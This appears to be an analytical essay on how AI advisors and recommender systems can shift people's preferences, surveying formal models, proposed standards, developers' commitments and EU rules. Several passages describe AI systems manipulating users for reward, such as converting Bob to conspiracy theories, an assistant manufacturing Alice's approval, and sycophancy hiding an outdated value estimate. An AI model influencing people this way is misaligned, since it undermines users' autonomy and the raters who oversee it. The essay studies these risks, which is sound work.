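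Engineers would have to use a substitute. They could choose one moral theory and score advice by it, which would give the advisor a fixed objective but build in any errors in the theory. They could ask a panel of philosophers, but the answers would depend on its members. They could score advice by what users would endorse after careful reflection, but an advisor that took part in the reflection could raise its score by influencing users' conclusions.

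Some partial tests of a moral advisor don't require agreement about ethics. Krügel and colleagues treat consistency as a minimum requirement, and engineers can check whether an advisor gives the same answer when only the wording changes. An advisor could still pass this test by giving the same wrong answer each time.

An advisor on policy can therefore resemble a Go program when it forecasts deaths and costs, as long as its score doesn't depend on what users do with the forecasts. When it recommends how much to spend to save a life, it has no comparable fixed score. User approval is easy to collect for every question, but using it as the score would give the advisor the same incentive as a recommender system on the questions where errors are hardest to detect.

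An AI advisor with a fixed objective could still lead everyone to the same conclusions. Professional Go players' openings converged even though the programs weren't rewarded for it. Similarly, if every transport ministry consulted a program that reported only deaths and costs, officials might gradually stop asking which regions benefit or whether a new road divides a village, because the program's answers never included those considerations.

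Different AI models can also give similar advice because they draw on similar sources. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party imaginary voters should support. According to FSI, a research institute at Stanford University, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to those with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could find online. The study included no real voters, so it shows that the models gave similar advice, but not whether anyone followed it.

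Similar advice doesn't always produce similar judgments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' values moved in the same direction, but neither their value priorities nor the advice they wrote became detectably more alike. Participants had started with different values and discussed the dilemma in their own ways. A ten-minute conversation is a poor guide to the effects of consulting the same advisor for years.

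When Go players' openings converged, researchers could check whether the players were also making better moves. If transport officials around the world all came to value preventing a death at $30 million, researchers couldn't tell from their agreement alone whether the officials had learned something about the value of life or had only consulted the same program.

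## Proposals for judging and limiting influence on preferences

To judge whether a change in someone's values was for the better, we need some values to judge it by, and the person had different ones before and after. In the first worked example, the user's chance of clicking A is 0.5, and two showings of B permanently raise her chance of clicking B from 0.3 to 0.8. If these probabilities measure how much she values each item, and the rise is a real change in taste, the value of ten rounds depends on which of her preferences we count.

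| Preferences that count | Ten showings of A | Ten showings of B |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The ones she has in each round | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Her final ones | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Showing B makes the user worse off by 2.0 according to her initial preferences, but better off by 3.0 according to her final ones. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because she won't miss B if she has only seen A, and she'll be glad she was shown B if she has come to love it.

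### A model in which rewards change

The usual mathematical model behind reinforcement learning has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so they can change how the person will score later actions. Judged from a fixed θ, a policy π (a way of choosing actions) is worth

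U_θ(π) = expected sum of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all steps

where s is the state before a step, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. If one policy is best for every θ the person could reach, it is the obvious choice. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The choice between A and B is ambiguous in this sense. Because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, the model covers more than preference shifts and doesn't distinguish them from other changes.

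In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but after becoming a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him. Most people would say Bob's first opinion should count. The scores could be the same if the AI had coaxed a shy person into joining a choir, but many of us would then side with the later opinion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we sometimes can't identify the right standard from the formal structure of a problem.

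They also prove when a system that maximizes people's current scores has an incentive to influence them. The proof covers cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness, and one action that switches the person permanently from the first to the second. If the average reward per step after the switch can exceed the best average without it by some positive margin, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. For the two-item user, the average is 0.8 after the switch and 0.5 without it, and a horizon of four rounds is long enough.

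### Initial preferences

The simplest way to remove the reward for changing the user's preferences is to score everything by her initial preferences. The recommender then shows A, which scores 5.0, rather than B, which scores 3.0. Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to outdated models of preferences also applies here, because the recommender would still show A if she came to love B through a friend.

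This standard can favor reversing or preventing a change in a person's preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and later loses interest by chance, the best policy by his initial preferences is to convert him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept them from changing, he will express the same ones again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might learn what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them.

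Judging an AI's influence by a person's initial preferences does not always keep the person as they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant scored by his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and then to remain one, while he scores every step of that life at −10. The assistant changes what he wants because his original wish could only come true that way.

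### The path without the system

A less rigid standard uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system. If the two-item user would have come to love B after four rounds anyway, the best choice under this standard is A for four rounds and B for the next six, worth 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. The standard allows her preferences to change without rewarding the system for speeding up the change.

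Whether the standard allows the change depends on what "without the system" means, and two reasonable baselines give opposite answers. If it means a life without the app, and nobody she knows likes B, her tastes never change and the standard favors A throughout. If it means random recommendations, as in the simulated recommender with a penalty for preference shifts, she has an even chance of seeing B each round. By the start of the fourth round, there is a 50% chance that she has seen B at least twice, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, more than A's 0.5. The standard then favors A for three rounds and B from then on, so the recommender changes her tastes after all.

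*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, suggests choosing the baseline by context. The baseline might be minimal intervention for some products and a human tutor for an educational system. This is sensible, but choosing the baseline then involves a value judgment, and a company would be tempted to choose one that already changes people as much as its product does.

The preferences people would have developed without the system may also be bad. If someone would have become addicted without help, this standard gives no weight to the preferences a good therapist might have helped them form. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but not where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

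### Later endorsement

Perhaps the person who has been through a change can best judge it. People often refine their views with experience, and a student who hated practicing the piano may be grateful for it ten years later. By this standard, showing B scores higher, 8.0 to 5.0.

It also gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and sincerely approves of how the assistant treated her, though the assistant produced that approval. Carroll and colleagues see a similar standard in ordinary chatbot training, where raters judge an answer after reading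 it, when it may already have persuaded them.

*Constructive Alignment* also uses later endorsement, but only as one of several limits on a system. At the end of the period, the person should not strongly prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. A separate limit requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences do not grow on average. Together, these limits would rule out an assistant that told Alice fast food was harmless, but not one that led her to care less about her health while her factual beliefs stayed accurate. An AI advisor that persuaded a transport official to pay more to prevent a death could pass both tests in the same way.

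A compromise is to give weight to both earlier and later selves, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed for choices that change a person's values. If her final preferences get weight w and her initial ones 1 − w, ten showings of B are worth

3(1 − w) + 8w = 3 + 5w

This exceeds A's 5.0 when w is above 0.4, so equal weights favor B by 5.5 to 5.0. Pettigrew's proposal is about how a person should choose for their own future selves. It is less convincing when a recommender makes the choice, since the later self whose preferences decide the result would not exist without the recommender.

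### Preferences about changing

None of these standards depends on whether she wanted to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that this distinguishes a welcome shift from manipulation. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that gradually changed his taste would benefit him. The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is a success if B stands for mushroom recipes and the user feels as he does, but a harm if B stands for gambling videos and she dreads becoming a gambler.

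People also care how their preferences change. Many would accept a new taste that came from reading and experience but object to acquiring the same taste through someone else's deliberate efforts. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would affect someone should ask permission before showing it. They compare this with film classifications, which warn people about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred for them. A user classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say whether she recognizes or wants that taste.

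This is the most attractive of the standards because it can permit education and forbid manipulation even when the two produce similar click data. It has two weaknesses. First, Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and then shift their preferences with their full consent. They believe meta-preferences are more stable, since a nearby burger restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They leave open how easily a system could alter meta-preferences. Second, asking permission requires a system that can predict how each recommendation will change each person, and such a system would make a company much better at manipulating people than it is now.

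### Limits on the size and speed of change

A regulator or designer who can't decide which preference changes are good might still limit how much change a system causes. *Constructive Alignment* proposes two caps on the gap between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline. One cap applies to each step and the other to the whole period.

If the baseline for the two-item user is that she never comes to like B, the gap is zero until she has seen B twice and 0.5 in every round after that. Always showing B produces a gap in eight rounds, for a total of 8 × 0.5 = 4.0. If the designers cap the total at 2.0, the recommender can show A for four rounds and then B for six, so that her taste is changed only for the last four. This yields 2.0 + 0.6 + 3.2 = 5.8 clicks, still more than the 5.0 from always showing A. The cap delays the change but doesn't prevent it, and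 she keeps her new taste after the period ends.

A cap of less than 0.5 on the gap at each step would prevent the change. The paper presents this cap as a limit on speed, but it restricts how far she is from the baseline at each step. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares average preferences. If a system were equally likely to push a moderate person to the far left or the far right, the average would stay in the center and the change would pass the test.

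Even a well-designed cap treats good and bad changes in preferences alike. It would apply equally to a language tutor that led a student to love Italian poetry and an app that led her to love slot machines. That may be acceptable for a video feed, since few people open one to change what they want, but it would defeat the purpose of therapy or teaching.

### Permitting influence or doing nothing

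Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including versions of most of those above, and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. For example, a standard that forbids any departure from the path preferences would take without the system permits only doing nothing in most of their cases.

They propose their own standard to avoid this. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on. One policy improves on another if it is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. This allows influence, provided that no version of the person would prefer having no system at all.

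How strict the standard is depends on what inaction means. If inaction leaves the two-item user with nothing, worth zero, always showing A, always showing B, and any mixture of the two all pass. None of these is better than another by both sets of preferences, so the standard gives no reason to choose one over another. If inaction instead leaves her with an older service that always shows A, any plan that includes B fails, since it is worth less than 5.0 by her initial preferences. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues say that when only inaction passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

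*Constructive Alignment* objects that this standard would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction passes by definition. The objection is fair for contested changes but overstated as a general criticism, since the standard prefers any policy that improves on inaction for all of a person's possible selves. A chatbot that helps someone fix a bicycle would usually meet that condition. More fundamentally, *Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence is normal and unavoidable and that designers should govern it, while Carroll and colleagues' standard puts the burden of proof on the system.

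The evidence for the dilemma consists of small invented examples. They show that each of the eight standards can fail, but they don't prove that every possible standard must fail or show how often the failures would occur with real people. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that we regularly help friends and children whose preferences are changing, and do so acceptably, without a theory of which self should count.

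### Assistants that hold people in place

Most of this debate is about systems that change people too much. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, in which a personal assistant keeps people's values from changing when circumstances do. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their model follows a user's values V, the assistant's estimate of those values M, and the values E that would serve the user best under current conditions. Leaving out other people and random variation, these change at the rates

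V: α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M: λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves V toward E. The assistant updates its estimate, M, at rate λ. Because M is built from the user's past, an assistant that acts on it faithfully also pulls the user back toward who they used to be, with strength α.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by a constant distance:

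v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's standard settings of v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence (α = 0) lags by 0.04. The lag rises to 0.08 at α = 0.1 and to 0.24 at α = 0.5. It is smaller when the assistant updates faster. For example, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag at α = 0.1 from 0.08 to 0.048.

In simulations of 1,000 users with assistants, Tomašev and colleagues also suddenly shifted E and measured how long people took to regain 90% of their earlier wellbeing. Recovery took longer with stronger influence, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. The users kept their assistants because in the model people trust an assistant that matches their values, even when those values no longer suit the world. Sycophancy makes it harder for users to recover because it hides how out of date the assistant's estimate is.

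The direction of these results follows from the model's assumptions. The model equates wellbeing with closeness to E, so anything that ties people to the past must hurt them when E moves. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims and that resisting a society's direction can be a moral necessity. If a society were becoming crueler, a slow assistant would protect its users. The assistant in the model also never promotes new values, so the simulations can't show whether a faster one would adapt to changes in people's values that it had caused.

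Still, the model shows a gap in the proposals for limiting change. The assistant gains nothing from keeping people's preferences from changing, so this is side-effect influence. A rule that limited how far preferences move from their starting point would reward it. Detecting it requires a comparison with how people's preferences would have developed without the assistant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit to

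AI developers have had to choose rules while this debate continues. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, includes a section called "No other objectives". It forbids the assistant to pursue goals beyond its instructions, such as revenue for OpenAI, and neither users nor developers can override it. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI separately commits not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

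The list of forbidden goals in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* does not mention keeping people on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section more broadly, as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" does not specify which preferences should be used to judge whether an hour of conversation was beneficial. The *Model Spec* partly answers this by saying that the assistant should assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that people have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This makes one set of preferences the default standard, though users' instructions can override it.

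Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses engagement more directly by telling Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who only wants working code doesn't have to learn to write it. This test has the same problem as later endorsement if conversations with Claude have shaped the person's reflection. The constitution also restricts the techniques Claude may use. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and suggests that Claude be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

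Outsiders can check how the assistants behave more easily than they can check what the makers optimize for. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that OpenAI wrote to cover 225 points in its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, which aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, so they could reveal an assistant that pushes upgrades but not one that slowly changes what a person wants over six months.

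Such tests also cannot show whether a company chose between versions of a model by how often users came back, as OpenAI partly did before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A company could make its commitment easier to verify by publishing the measures it used to choose each release and letting an independent auditor confirm them.

### European rules on manipulation and recommender systems

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the purpose or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

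The ban therefore depends on both a system's technique and its effect, not on its objective, so a company may maximize viewing time. The ban also covers decisions rather than preferences, so a feed that gave someone a lasting taste for angry commentary, without deceiving them or leading to any particular harmful decision, would probably fall outside it. The words "would not otherwise have made" require the same comparison with life without the system that makes the philosophical standard hard to apply. An outsider might document a deceptive technique from screenshots, but would usually need an experiment or the company's own records to show that it changed people's decisions.

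The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems more directly. Online platforms must explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behavior. They must pay for an independent audit every year, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to public debate, minors and people's wellbeing.

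The duty to explain recommendations discloses part of the system's objective, and the duty to reduce risks covers its effects on people. Anyone can check whether a platform offers a feed without profiling, but checking that the published factors match the software is much harder. The Act does let approved researchers request internal data. The feed-switching experiment on X suggests that the alternative feed may also come too late for people whose opinions have already changed.

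In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok has the right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

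The case targets design features and their effects on behavior. It is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on showing that anyone's preferences changed. A person who scrolls until 2 a.m. and wishes they had stopped has the same preferences as before, and the app has served those preferences badly. Outsiders can see whether TikTok removes infinite scroll or adds breaks at night. Researchers would need TikTok's records of what it showed users and how it scored each video to find out whether the recommender has stopped favoring videos that keep people up.
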